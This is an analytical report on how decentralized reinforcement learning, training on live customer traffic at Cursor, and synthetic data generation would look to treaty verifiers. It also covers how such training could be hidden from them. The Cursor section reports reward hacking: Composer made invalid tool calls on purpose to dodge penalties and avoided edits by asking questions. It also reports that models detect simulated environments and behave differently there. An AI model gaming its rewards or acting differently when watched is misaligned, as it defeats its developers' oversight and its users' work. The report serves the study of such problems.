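Producing a full batch with new weights therefore took 36 or 43 minutes, and the trainer finished about two steps in that time, so Prime Intellect trained on attempts from weights two steps old. The trainer's chips were rarely idle, because the next batch was usually ready when they finished the last one. In an earlier test on a model with 1.5 billion weights, lags of up to four steps did not slow learning compared with a synchronous run.

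### Checking strangers' work

A volunteer who wanted credit for less work could run a smaller model, cut replies short or pick easy problems. Prime Intellect's main defense was TOPLOC, which records a fingerprint of the model's internal state every 32 tokens as a volunteer's machine writes a reply. This slows the machine by about 1%. A validator then runs the finished reply through the correct model and compares fingerprints, allowing for tiny numerical differences between chips. Checking is up to 100 times faster than writing, because the validator already has every token and can process them all in parallel. Validators tested random samples, usually within a minute. When a file failed, the system penalized the machine that had sent it and removed that machine from the pool.

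Other checks covered ways around the fingerprints:

- A volunteer could write the text with a small model and run the correct model over it once to get valid fingerprints. Validators looked for the resulting excess of tokens that the correct model finds improbable.
- A reply had to run to the maximum length or end with a stop marker to which the model gave a probability above 0.1.
- A formula based on the machine's address, the step and its number of submissions so far determined which problems it got.
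- Reported scores had to fall within an allowed range. This alone would not catch a volunteer who reported a 1 for a wrong answer.

These checks closely resemble the recomputation that a treaty verifier might use, and they worked on hardware Prime Intellect did not control. But they establish only which model wrote the text. Honestly generated rollouts would pass the same checks in an inspected data center, and the inspector would still not know whether the text had been sent to a customer or used for training.

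### Four-fifths of the computing

Jaghouar and colleagues put the computing used for inference at 4.5 times that used for training in one place, and at about four times in another. At either ratio, volunteers who ran inference and did not update the model's weights did roughly 80% of the computing.

Part of the reason is filtering. The trainer discarded every problem on which all 16 attempts succeeded or all failed, and collected more attempts until it had a full batch of useful ones. Jaghouar and colleagues had already removed problems that were too easy or too hard for a smaller model. In a test on a model with 7 billion weights, rewards barely improved without that earlier step.

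Filtering probably doesn't explain the whole ratio. If learning from a token takes three times the arithmetic of generating it, a ratio of 4.5 would mean that the trainer used only about 7% of the tokens the volunteers' chips generated. More likely, the ratio partly reflects the chips' capacity, much of which inference leaves unused. A treaty that limits or reports FLOP would have to specify whether it counts the arithmetic a chip performs or the arithmetic it could have performed.

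Jaghouar and colleagues expect inference's share to rise. Fewer attempts succeed on harder tasks, so a trainer needs more attempts to find a useful signal.

### What the model gained

The model improved only slightly on public benchmarks.

| Benchmark | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 76.6 | 78.8 | +2.2 |
| AIME 2025 (competition math) | 64.8 | 64.9 | +0.1 |
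| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 | +1.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 66.3 | 66.8 | +0.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 | −1.9 |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so even the largest gain is less than one problem. The model also didn't learn to keep to the requested length, but scores on the training tasks rose significantly in both runs. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small benchmark gains to QwQ-32B's extensive earlier reinforcement learning, and say larger gains would probably require a better starting model or better tasks.

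Hacker News commenters soon pointed this out, in a thread that the site frontpage reproduces. One described the result as a gain of 0.5%, give or take 1%, and the average change over the five benchmarks is 0.5 points. Another replied that the product was the infrastructure, not the model. A third asked how much the result meant when QwQ-32B's pretraining had not been distributed.

For a verifier, the reply about infrastructure is mostly right. The run showed that a trainer can train a model on attempts sent over the internet from machines it doesn't control. It did not show that the method can make a model much better, but it was a poor test of that because it lasted two weeks and used a model that had already had similar training.

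### What a cap on data rates would have done

Distributing training is usually hard because the chips have to synchronize constantly, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explained before the INTELLECT-2 run. In that run, only the trainer had this problem. The volunteers' machines, which did about 80% of the computing, did not need to exchange data with one another.

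Pretraining a model of this size with ten-second steps would require each copy to send and receive about 6.4 GB of gradients per second. INTELLECT-2's broadcast ran at 74 MB per second, nearly 90 times less. The broadcast would also fit under a cap that leaves room for an ordinary commercial service, since 72 chips streaming wrapped tokens to customers could send 180 MB per second. A verifier could set a tighter cap on incoming data, because customers' prompts are only text. But coding assistants receive very long prompts, so that cap couldn't be extremely low.

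A cap of 1 MB per second, the rounded figure for bare tokens, would have stopped the run as Prime Intellect designed it, because each machine would have needed 17 hours to download the weights. With the partial refreshes developed since, the download would take about ten minutes.

The trainer is easier to restrict if its gradients cross a point that the verifier monitors. Each step involved eight updates, so a trainer made up of several server groups would exchange about 0.5 TB per group in each direction. At 74 MB per second this would take almost two hours, while the whole step took 22 minutes. But a trainer that does only a fifth of the computing needs fewer chips, and for a model of this size it might fit inside a single group, where an interconnect limit doesn't apply.

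*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes the governance problem more generally. Large data centers are attractive places to apply controls because they are easy to detect and few organizations own them. Training methods that need less communication between chips weaken both advantages.

### Larger gains and larger models

Later work has dealt with several of INTELLECT-2's weaknesses. Its gains seem to have been small because of the starting model. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* reports runs on a platform called grail, where anonymous participants generated rollouts over links of about 400 megabits per second. Two models with 7 billion weights gained 50 percentage points on a set of math problems and 49 on a set of programming problems. The test problems were held out from the same collections as the training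 problems, so these gains are not directly comparable with INTELLECT-2's. The average weight refresh was only 108 MB. The trainer was a single Nvidia B200 chip, so there was no gradient traffic between chips.

Broadcasting all the weights would not have worked for much larger models. At INTELLECT-2's speed, a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would take five hours to reach a rollout machine. *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with a model of only 8 billion weights. A full refresh over a one-gigabit-per-second link took 128 seconds, while the rollouts took only 45 seconds. The paper's system instead sends partial refreshes, which were 79 times smaller than full ones. With chips in up to four regions of the world, it came within 9% of the speed of a single tightly connected cluster.

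Ruan and colleagues also object that Prime Intellect's method copes with slow broadcasts by accepting a lag of several steps, which they say harms the model. Prime Intellect's own test found no harm at lags of up to four steps, but it used a very small model and replies of at most about 2,000 tokens. It therefore doesn't settle the question for large models on long tasks. *ECHO-2* (2026), which has one central trainer and a distributed fleet, limits the lag by setting a maximum age for the attempts it trains on. *Train High, Ship Low* (2026) notes that INTELLECT-2 and ECHO-2 both still send every worker the full model, and that some kinds of training tolerate little lag. It sends small adapters instead.

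Commercial developers have since used the same division of work for models far larger than INTELLECT-2. According to Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL is cheaper than you think*, Cursor's Composer 2 run spread its rollouts over three and sometimes four clusters around the world. Fireworks AI supplied the inference and sells this service, so it has an interest in making the method look good. In its example, a full set of weights is 1,024 GiB and the average update is 20.3 GiB. That update would take about five minutes to send at INTELLECT-2's broadcast speed. Prime Intellect needed three times as long for a model with about a thirtieth as many weights. Even with occasional full copies, traffic between regions over 50 steps was 94% lower than if the full weights had been sent at every step.

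Cognition, another maker of coding agents, also trained its SWE-1.7 model this way. CoreWeave's *Training Cognition SWE-1.7* (2026), a conference talk announcement, describes separate training and inference, compressed weight updates sent between data centers, and frequent hardware failures. The quality of the resulting model is harder to judge. A commenter in mekpro's Hacker News thread, *SWE-1.7 Reach Near GPT 5.5 and Opus Intelligence*, remarked that Cursor's and Cognition's benchmarks each favored its owner's model, probably because both companies train and test on similar data from their own users.

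Small developers can use the method too. *Async GRPO with LoRA across HF Jobs* (Dirhoussi, 2026) describes how to run the trainer and the rollout servers as separate rented jobs on different machines. The smallest possible adapter is a few megabytes, so the jobs can exchange it through ordinary cloud storage, without a direct connection.

### The trainer and the question of scale

According to Fireworks AI, the trainer still needs dense, tightly connected hardware. The weight-sparsity work that reports the grail runs also tested a way to loosen this requirement. Four trainer copies each made several updates alone, usually eight, then exchanged only the changes large enough to alter the rounded weights and saved the rest for later. For a model with 7 billion weights, each copy sent 1.77 GB per exchange, compared with 30.5 GB for the full set of changes, and learned about as well. But the four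 copies ran in one server, the data volumes were calculated rather than measured on a network, and longer gaps between exchanges made learning unstable because the rollouts became too old. No one has publicly demonstrated the method on a model with hundreds of billions of weights.

In December 2025, Epoch AI called INTELLECT-2 the largest decentralized reinforcement learning run so far, and estimated that the largest pretraining runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computing than frontier models. It thought volunteer projects probably wouldn't catch up this decade, because gathering enough chips would be harder than solving the bandwidth problem. Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting. Epoch AI sees that run's success as preparation for larger decentralized ones, but the choice also suggests that even a company built around distributed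 computing prefers a single cluster when it can get one.

This forecast is about volunteers, but a government breaking a treaty could instead generate rollouts in several large data centers that it had declared as inference-only and hide only the trainer. At INTELLECT-2's ratio, the hidden site would need about a fifth of the total computing power. That would be easier to conceal than the whole run, but it would still be a large facility for a frontier model.

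INTELLECT-2 was an open project that published its code and data and recorded contributions on a shared ledger, so it had no need to hide its training. A government running a similar project in secret would have to disguise the regular arrival of new weights at sites that supposedly ran a fixed model, and explain why so much of their output went to one place. The training itself would be easier to organize, because a government trusts its own machines and could leave out the fingerprints, penalties and validators.

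## Learning from live customers: Cursor's coding models

INTELLECT-2's volunteers knew they were producing training data. Cursor, a company that makes an AI-assisted code editor, gets some of its rollouts from ordinary customers at work. It puts a version of its model into the product, records how users react, turns the reactions into rewards, updates the weights, and deploys the new version a few hours later. SpaceX has since bought the company and renamed the product Grok Build (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*).

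### Rewarding accepted suggestions

Cursor first used this method on Tab, a small model that guesses a programmer's next edit. The programmer accepts the guess by pressing the Tab key. The model runs on every user action, and *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports that this came to more than 400 million requests a day in September 2025. Wrong guesses distract people, so the engineers wanted the model to make no suggestion when the user was unlikely to accept one. They changed the weights of the Tab model itself, whereas GitHub's rival product, Copilot, had used a small separate model to filter out weak suggestions.

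In the simplified version that Jackson and colleagues give, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts with probability $p$, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns +0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance earns −0.15. Training for a higher average reward therefore teaches the model to show only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

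The update rule is a standard one, called the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ R(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $J$ for the average reward, $s$ for the state of the user's code, $a$ for what the model did (a particular suggestion, or nothing), $\pi_\theta$ for the probability the model gave to that action, and $R$ for the reward. The average has to run over actions the current model took. After an update, the old records come from a different model, so Cursor has to deploy the new version and collect fresh reactions before the next step. This took 1.5 to 2 hours. At 400 million requests a day, 25 to 33 million arrive in that time, though Cursor can't train on all of them because some users have forbidden it.

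The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before. Almost all of the gain came from showing users fewer wrong guesses.

### A new Composer every five hours

Composer is Cursor's larger model, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code to complete a task. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar loop for it. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens of users' interactions with the current version, converts them into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor then runs its tests on the new version and deploys it if nothing has become significantly worse.

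| | Tab | Composer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data per cycle | Up to 25–33 million requests | Billions of tokens |
| Length of a cycle | 1.5–2 hours | About 5 hours |
| New versions per day, at most | 12–16 | About 5 |
| Reported change | 21% fewer suggestions, 28% higher acceptance rate | Edits that stay in the code +2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages −3.13%, delay −10.3% |

The Composer figures come from an A/B test, in which different users get different versions at the same time. Cursor did not publish the baseline rates or the number of users, so it is hard to say how much the changes matter. They look small next to the results of its other methods. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, further pretraining on code followed by reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions raised the score on Cursor's own benchmark to 61.3, from 36.0 for the base model, Kimi K2.5.

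Jackson and colleagues argue for training on live users because a developer can simulate a programmer's computer fairly well but not the programmer. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, gives another reason in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. He says models sometimes detect that they are in a simulated environment and try tricks there that they don't use in production.

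But live training is inefficient. In a simulation, a developer can have the model attempt the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the results, whereas a customer's request produces one attempt. Customer reactions are a noisy signal, so each update needs a very large batch of them, and training chips sit idle while they come in. A bad attempt also does more harm, because a customer receives it. Cassano points out that the model has to be good before live training can start, since nobody would use a bad one and there would be no feedback. So live training is a way to improve a finished product, and on the published evidence it probably can't replace the earlier stages of training.

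### Rewards the model could exploit

Jackson and colleagues describe two failures, both caused by gaps in the reward. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. A failed task received a negative reward but an invalid call received none, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

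In the other, subtler failure, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so a reply that changed no code carried no risk. Its editing rate fell steeply until the engineers changed the reward. Tab's reward also gives 0 for doing nothing, but there the engineers had chosen the point at which doing nothing should score higher than making a suggestion. Composer's reward had no such point, and the incentive to avoid editing never reversed.

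Jackson and colleagues think cheating is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with, because real users notice when their work isn't getting done, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score. That is plausible for crude cheating. But the engineers caught the problem with the clarifying questions through monitoring, and they might not detect a model that learned to please users in less visible ways.

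### One request, two purposes

When a Cursor user makes a request, the editor sends it to the company's backend, which assembles the final prompt and passes it to the machines that run the model. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, requests take this route even when customers supply their own key for a model provider. The editor then receives the reply and records what the user does with it.

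The serving machines do the same arithmetic on the same tokens whether or not Cursor will train on the request. A tap that captured every byte would record the same data in both cases, and recomputation would find a match in both. Cursor may not even have decided at the time of the request, because a developer can store requests and choose which ones to train on weeks after the customer has received the answer.

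The developer's customers have also already paid for the inference in this loop. Cassano calls it a myth that reinforcement learning needs far more inference than training. Because the update takes about three times as much arithmetic as the inference, he says a fully optimized system should need about a third as many chips for inference as for training. (INTELLECT-2's ratio of inference to training was about four to one, on much less optimized machines.) With live traffic, the developer doesn't need to buy even that third. A limit on research computing would need a category for customer inference that a developer later trains on.

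During the Composer 2 training run, Cursor also used some of the chips serving its previous model to generate training rollouts at hours when few people were using that model. This evens out the daily rise and fall in chip use caused by customer traffic, although selling cheap overnight processing would do the same.

Simulated sessions are also hard to recognize from their content, because Cursor designs them to resemble real ones and runs a copy of its production backend to support them. Unlike live traffic, however, they include many attempts at an identical task. A verifier who saw the same opening prompt arrive 16 times would have some reason to suspect reinforcement learning, but a training run that used only customers' requests would not produce this clue.

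### Logs going out, checkpoints coming in

The remaining evidence is in the data transfers before and after the request. Records of what users did have to reach a trainer, and new weights have to reach the serving machines.

The records are small, at 2 GB per billion tokens (two bytes each), so a cycle that used ten billion tokens would need an average of about 1.1 MB per second over five hours. If the trainer also needed to know which experts the serving machines chose, the records would be far larger, at about 480 GB per billion tokens, but Cursor describes that technique for its simulated training and not for the live loop.

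The serving machines also don't have to send out the records as a separate stream. Cursor's backend already handles every prompt and reply, so it can keep a copy and send it to the trainer later. A tap around the serving machines would record only the ordinary reply to the customer. The verifier would have to monitor what enters the trainer, which requires knowing where the trainer is.

The weights are better evidence, because they must reach the machines that serve customers. Jackson and colleagues wrote in the Tab post that most other providers deploy a new model only every few months. Cursor could deploy a new Composer about five times a day. A service with a fixed model also loads weights whenever it starts another copy, but a tap that hashes the traffic would record the same fingerprint each time. For Cursor, it would record a new one every few hours.

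A bandwidth cap high enough to allow a commercial service would not stop these deliveries, just as it would not have stopped INTELLECT-2's broadcasts. Sending a full copy of a trillion-weight model, about 1 TB, every five hours averages 56 MB per second, against 74 MB per second for those broadcasts. Partial updates are smaller. In the simulated Composer 2 run, they were a handful of gigabytes per step, and the inference clusters downloaded them from ordinary cloud storage. Updates in a live loop may be larger, because each step is bigger and changes more of the rounded weights.

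Frequent new versions don't prove that a company is training on customer interactions. It might be fixing bugs, testing several versions, or loading adapters for individual clients. But few companies would have another reason to replace the whole model several times a day. The operator would also have to declare each version before a verifier could rerun anything on it.

The pace may not last. Users now react within about an hour of a suggested edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work unattended for several hours at a time, which would make feedback rarer and clearer. Cassano says Cursor is shortening the cycle for now but will have to lengthen it again later. An operator who wanted to avoid attention could lengthen it much further, but would then be training on reactions to an out-of-date model.

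### Slower loops, and customers who opt out

Training on live traffic doesn't require a fast loop. In July 2026, Cursor announced a model it had trained jointly with SpaceX's AI division, SpaceXAI. According to the announcement, *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt*, the training data included trillions of tokens that capture real developers working with agents. A trillion tokens is about 2 TB, which fits on a single disk. An AI company can use data like this once, to train a new model, in which case its serving machines receive new weights no more often than any other company's.

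It is unclear how much the customer data helped. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports that the next version received extra training on anonymized Cursor workflow data, and that its score on Cursor's benchmark rose from 66.7% to 69.9% at the same effort setting. But SpaceXAI also trained it for longer, on more model-generated data and with a better optimizer.

Other developers learn from their customers too. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a Stanford study of chatbot developers' privacy policies, found that every developer it examined trains on users' chats by default. Most let users opt out, but some do not. Anthropic's training notice lists narrower categories: conversations that users submit as feedback, that the company flags for breaking its rules, or that users have opted to share. Customers can also shape a model without any of their text entering the training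 data. AI Engineer (2026) summarized a conference talk in which a Cursor speaker described using feedback and product metrics to decide which tests and training tasks to build next.

Cursor promises not to train on data from customers who have its Privacy Mode on. It may store and train on other customers' prompts, code and editor actions. According to Cursor's *Privacy and data*, the mode is on by default for teams, and administrators can stop members from turning it off. Cursor reports a total volume of trillions of tokens and uses billions per cycle, so it can presumably exclude many customers and still have enough data for a batch. Zed, a competing editor, trains its edit-prediction model only on open-source code under permissive licenses, and only if the user opts in.

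A tap can't distinguish between any of these customers. The privacy settings could still help an inspector with access to a company's records, because the company has to track which requests it may train on, and the inspector could compare that list with the training data. But the settings are a promise to customers, and a government that wanted the data for a secret training run could override them.

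Network traffic can reveal data collection when a company takes more than its service needs. In July 2026 a security researcher found that a separate SpaceXAI coding tool, then called Grok Build, was uploading much more of customers' code than its tasks required, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). The uploads appeared to stop soon afterwards, without users installing an update, and SpaceXAI promised to delete what it had received. The excess was visible from outside, whatever the code was for, but there is no excess to detect when a company stores only the prompts it needs to answer.

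The European Union relies on declarations instead. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must publish whether they trained a model on user interactions by the time it goes on the EU market. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), updated for Grok 4.6, says that the company did, but does not give the volume of user data. It lists June 2026 as the latest date of data collection, but adds that the company continues to refine the model on newer data. A declaration for a named release can become outdated when the model's weights keep changing under the same name.

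## Generating a trillion tokens of synthetic training data

The one clue to Cursor's loop is that its serving machines receive new weights every few hours. Machines that generate synthetic data don't need new weights. They load a model once, run it unchanged for days or weeks, and write the results to storage.

Developers now generate trillions of tokens of synthetic training data. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 400 billion weights that the US company Arcee pretrained on 17 trillion tokens. The data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the project, about 6.5 trillion of them by rewriting web pages. *K2-Horizon* (2026), on a family of open models from a university in Abu Dhabi, reports about 10 trillion synthetic tokens in a pretraining corpus of 22 trillion. A smaller project at Hugging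 Face, which hosts open models and datasets, is more useful for a verifier because the company published the job's speed, chip time and software settings.

### Kinds of synthetic data

*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) defines synthetic data as any training material that an automated pipeline produces, not only model-written text. This includes the rollouts of a reinforcement learning run if a check decides which ones to keep. Developers also generate several kinds of data in advance.

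Most of Arcee's synthetic data is rephrased web text. The developer gives a model a web page and an instruction, such as to rewrite the page as a list of questions and answers. The output presents roughly the same facts in a different form. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) distinguishes this from textbook-style data, which a model writes without a source page.

Worked solutions are answers to problems, usually in math or programming. *SERA* (2026) describes how a pipeline called SWE-smith makes them for software repair. SWE-smith inserts a bug into a working program so that some of its tests fail, has a model describe the bug, and asks a strong model to fix it. It then reruns the tests to check the fix. With Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7, each example cost about $0.52.

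Reasoning traces record the steps that lead to an answer. A developer can have a model attempt a problem many times and keep only the attempts that reach the right answer. This resembles reinforcement learning, but the model that writes the traces stays fixed, and the training software later treats the traces as ordinary text. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) points out that in common pipelines a model also writes the tests, so the quality of the data can't exceed what those tests can detect.

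Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. The first model is the teacher and the second the student. In the simplest form the student learns to predict the text the teacher wrote, just as in pretraining. A fuller form uses the teacher's probabilities for every token it could have written:

$$L = -\sum_{v} p(v)\,\log q(v)$$

where $p(v)$ is the teacher's probability for token $v$, $q(v)$ is the student's, and training lowers $L$. The choice matters for network traffic. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, the fuller form needs about 256 KB for each position in the text, whereas the text alone needs two bytes. A tap would easily notice the fuller form if the teacher and student sat on opposite sides of it, but distillation from text alone also works. Hugging Face used mostly the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 for the post-training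 of its own SmolLM3 model.

### The Hugging Face campaign

*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) tests which ways of rewriting web text produce the best pretraining data. According to Hugging Face's playbook on the project, the team ran 90 experiments, generated over a trillion tokens and used 12.7 years of chip time, or about 111,000 chip-hours.

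In a typical experiment, Niklaus and colleagues had a model rewrite about 10 billion tokens of web text. They then trained a model with 1.2 billion weights from scratch on 21 billion tokens, half synthetic and half original, and tested it on 12 benchmarks. Across experiments, they varied the instruction, the source text and the generating model, which ranged from 135 million to 27 billion weights.

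The instruction mattered most. Data in four formats (math problems, tables, lists of frequently asked questions and tutorials) beat DCLM, the best ordinary web dataset tested. The size of the generating model hardly mattered above about a billion weights. Data from the 1-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3 led to an average score of 15.31, against 14.76 for data from the 27-billion-weight version. Data from Hugging Face's own small model, SmolLM2, led to the highest score.

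They then used the best settings to produce a public dataset, FinePhrase.

| | FinePhrase |
| --- | --- |
| Source text | 339 million web pages, chosen for educational content |
| Instructions | Four, each applied to every page |
| Generating model | SmolLM2, 1.7 billion weights |
| Output | 1.35 billion texts, 486 billion tokens |
| Chips | 100 Nvidia H100s |
| Speed | About 9,200 tokens per second per chip |
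| Chip time | About 14,700 hours |
| Calendar time | About two weeks, or six days without interruptions |

Each chip ran a complete copy of the model, which is only about 3.4 GB, and processed its own share of the pages, so the chips did not need to communicate. Part of the speed came from a shortcut that suits rewriting, in which the software guesses up to 32 tokens ahead from phrases that have already appeared and the model checks the guesses in one pass. Together with some memory tuning, this made generation 1.75 times faster for SmolLM2.

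At FinePhrase's speed, generating a trillion tokens would take about 30,000 chip-hours. That is less than a third of what DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, though FinePhrase used a faster type of chip. Larger models need more chip time. OpenAI's open model with 120 billion weights generated 6,117 tokens per second per chip in Hugging Face's tests, and at that rate a trillion tokens would take about 45,000 chip-hours. REWIRE, an earlier project, used a model with 70 billion weights and a longer instruction, and at its rate a trillion tokens would take about 880,000 chip-hours.

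### Two terabytes

At two bytes per token, a trillion tokens is

$$10^{12} \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 2 \text{ TB}$$

A trillion tokens at two bytes each take up 2 TB. One gradient exchange for a model with 671 billion weights is 1.34 TB, so the dataset is about as large as one and a half exchanges, or 15 seconds of pretraining at ten seconds per step. Two bytes per token is realistic for stored data. The four K2-Horizon datasets that are mainly generated text take up 16.3 TB, which is about 1.6 bytes per token if they hold most of K2-Horizon's 10 trillion synthetic tokens.

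The 8 trillion synthetic tokens used for Trinity Large come to about 16 TB. Its published batch sizes imply roughly 140,000 pretraining steps, and in each step every copy of the model had to send and receive about 0.8 TB of gradients. That is about 110,000 TB in each direction per copy, or about 7,000 times the size of the synthetic data.

The output rate is just as unremarkable. A FinePhrase chip produced about 18 KB per second, so 72 of them would produce 1.3 MB per second, close to the 1.4 MB per second that Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimated for 72 chips doing ordinary inference. A single link capped at 1 MB per second could carry the entire FinePhrase output in about 11 days, less time than the job took.

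More data goes into the servers than comes out. The source pages contain about 350 billion tokens, or 0.7 TB, and sending them separately for each of the four instructions brings the input to 2.8 TB. An operator under a tight cap could send each page once and apply all four instructions to it, or put the pages on the servers' disks before the job began.

Traffic per chip also falls as the generating model gets larger, because each chip generates fewer tokens per second. At REWIRE's rate, a chip outputs about 0.6 KB per second, a thirtieth of the FinePhrase figure. A verifier looking for unusually heavy token traffic would therefore be least likely to notice the operator with the largest generating model.

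### Beside a batch service for paying customers

Several AI companies sell batch processing, in which a customer submits many requests at once and accepts replies hours later for a lower price. This is the commercial service that most resembles data generation.

| | Data generation | Batch service | What a tap could record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shape of the load | Steady at full capacity until the job ends | Steady if there are enough orders | Volume over time |
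| Source of the prompts | One stored dataset and a few instructions | Many customers, outside the building | The sending machine; repeated wording if the content is readable |
| Destination of the output | The operator's own storage | Back to the customers | The receiving machine |
| Need for fast replies | None | Low | Delay between prompt and reply |

The first and last rows distinguish data generation from live chat but not from batch work. A generation job always has the next page waiting, so its load lacks the daily rise and fall of chat. Hugging Face let each chip work on up to 2,048 pages at once. At that limit, each text would have grown by only 4.5 tokens per second, which is slow for a chatbot but wouldn't matter to a batch customer.

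Repeated instructions are a better clue. A verifier who could read the prompts would notice four instructions each used 339 million times. But batch customers also send one instruction with thousands of documents, for example to translate a catalog or sort complaints, so the difference is mostly scale.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates counting the chips in a job as unlikely to identify large-scale training between states, because there is in effect only one customer, who can split a big job into small ones that look harmless. Splitting a training run takes some ingenuity, but FinePhrase needed no splitting because it consisted of 100 separate single-chip jobs from the start.

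The last and clearest difference is where the output goes. FinePhrase's software saved its results after every 100,000 pages and uploaded them to a public site. Based on the average text length, each chip would have finished a file of about 70 MB roughly once an hour. An operator who kept the data would write the same files to internal storage. A tap at the building's edge would then record almost nothing, while one on the storage network would record a steady accumulation of text that no customer collects. This isn't proof, because companies also store replies for billing, debugging and safety reviews, and an operator could imitate a customer by sending the requests from an outside account and receiving the output there.

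Synthetic data is sometimes generated to fill a customer's order. The SWE-smith examples came from one of Anthropic's commercial models, presumably through ordinary paid access, so any check made with a tap would have shown Anthropic's machines serving a customer. The developer can then train the student model on chips unconnected to Anthropic.

As with Cursor's requests, rerunning the recorded prompts on the declared model would reproduce the recorded outputs. A limit on training FLOP would miss the whole job unless it also counted the FLOP used to generate data.

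### How much it helps

The best FinePhrase format, tables, gave an average score of 17.18 out of 100, against 13.77 for DCLM and 13.54 for the best earlier synthetic dataset. Niklaus and colleagues repeated part of the work with different random starting points, and the scores varied by less than half a point. Synthetic data helped at every proportion they tried between 10% and 90% of the training mix, and most between 60% and 80%.

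All the scores are low because the models are tiny and saw little text. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from knowledge and how much from practice with the format of the tests. The table format raised the score on SQuAD, a reading test, by almost 19 points, and a page that a model has turned into questions and answers looks a lot like SQuAD. Niklaus and colleagues raise this problem themselves.

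Two other projects partly avoid the problem by measuring how well a model predicts ordinary web text. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) trained models with 300 million weights on 200 million tokens of real text. Adding versions of that text rephrased by a larger model improved the small models' predictions of unseen real text. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) also reports gains for models with up to 2 billion weights, given a tenth of the recommended amount of text. These settings favor synthetic data because real text was scarce by design, but frontier developers may be heading toward the same shortage.

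The effect on training computation is probably more important for a treaty. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that DatologyAI's method trained a model with 8 billion weights to the same accuracy up to 7.7 times faster than training on RedPajama, an open web dataset, and up to 2.7 times faster than training on an earlier synthetic dataset. DatologyAI sells data curation, and RedPajama is an old and fairly weak baseline, but academic work also suggests large gains. According to Hugging Face, the tests of more than 1,000 models behind *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* found that a mix with about 30% rephrased text could speed up pretraining by a factor of five to ten. If even a factor of two holds at the frontier, an operator that generated data first could get the same model with half the training computation. A cap on training would then restrain the operator much less than it appears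 to.

The strongest results for purely synthetic training come from *It's All Training* (2026), by the French company PleIAs and several universities. Its corpus, SYNTH, has about 80 billion tokens, all written by models from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and some smaller sources. A 600-million-weight model trained on SYNTH beat identical models trained on Wikipedia text or educational PDFs by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests. Only the other two had separate post-training.

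Hugging Face got a very different result with an earlier release of SYNTH. Its 1.2-billion-weight model scored 10.03 when trained on SYNTH and 13.77 when trained on DCLM. Hugging Face used different tests and much less training than PleIAs, and it compared SYNTH with DCLM, on which PleIAs did not train a model. SYNTH probably teaches a narrow range of material very efficiently. *It's All Training* reports that its models lag on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web.

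### Where it stops helping

Rewriting loses some of the variety of human text. In Hugging Face's experiments, models trained only on synthetic data did worse than models trained on a mix, scoring 12.32 against 14.30 for tutorials. The rewritten formats also did worse than DCLM on tests of everyday common sense, such as predicting how an ordinary scene continues.

A generator that follows instructions too closely makes its output more repetitive, a problem Niklaus and colleagues call template collapse. When asked for math problems, Alibaba's Qwen3 produced a complete problem and solution every time, but 115 of 1,000 outputs opened with identical text. Only 68% of SmolLM2's outputs had complete solutions, but its most common opening appeared only three times. Models trained on SmolLM2's messier data scored higher.

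Model collapse is a more serious failure, in which models train on their own output over several generations and lose the rarer parts of language. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* says the effect is strongest when synthetic data progressively replaces real data, and that mixing in real data in each generation can reduce it. Developers generally do this, so model collapse isn't much of an obstacle in practice. K2-Horizon's developers chose their mix by predicting benchmark scores at full scale, and it still included a large share of web text.

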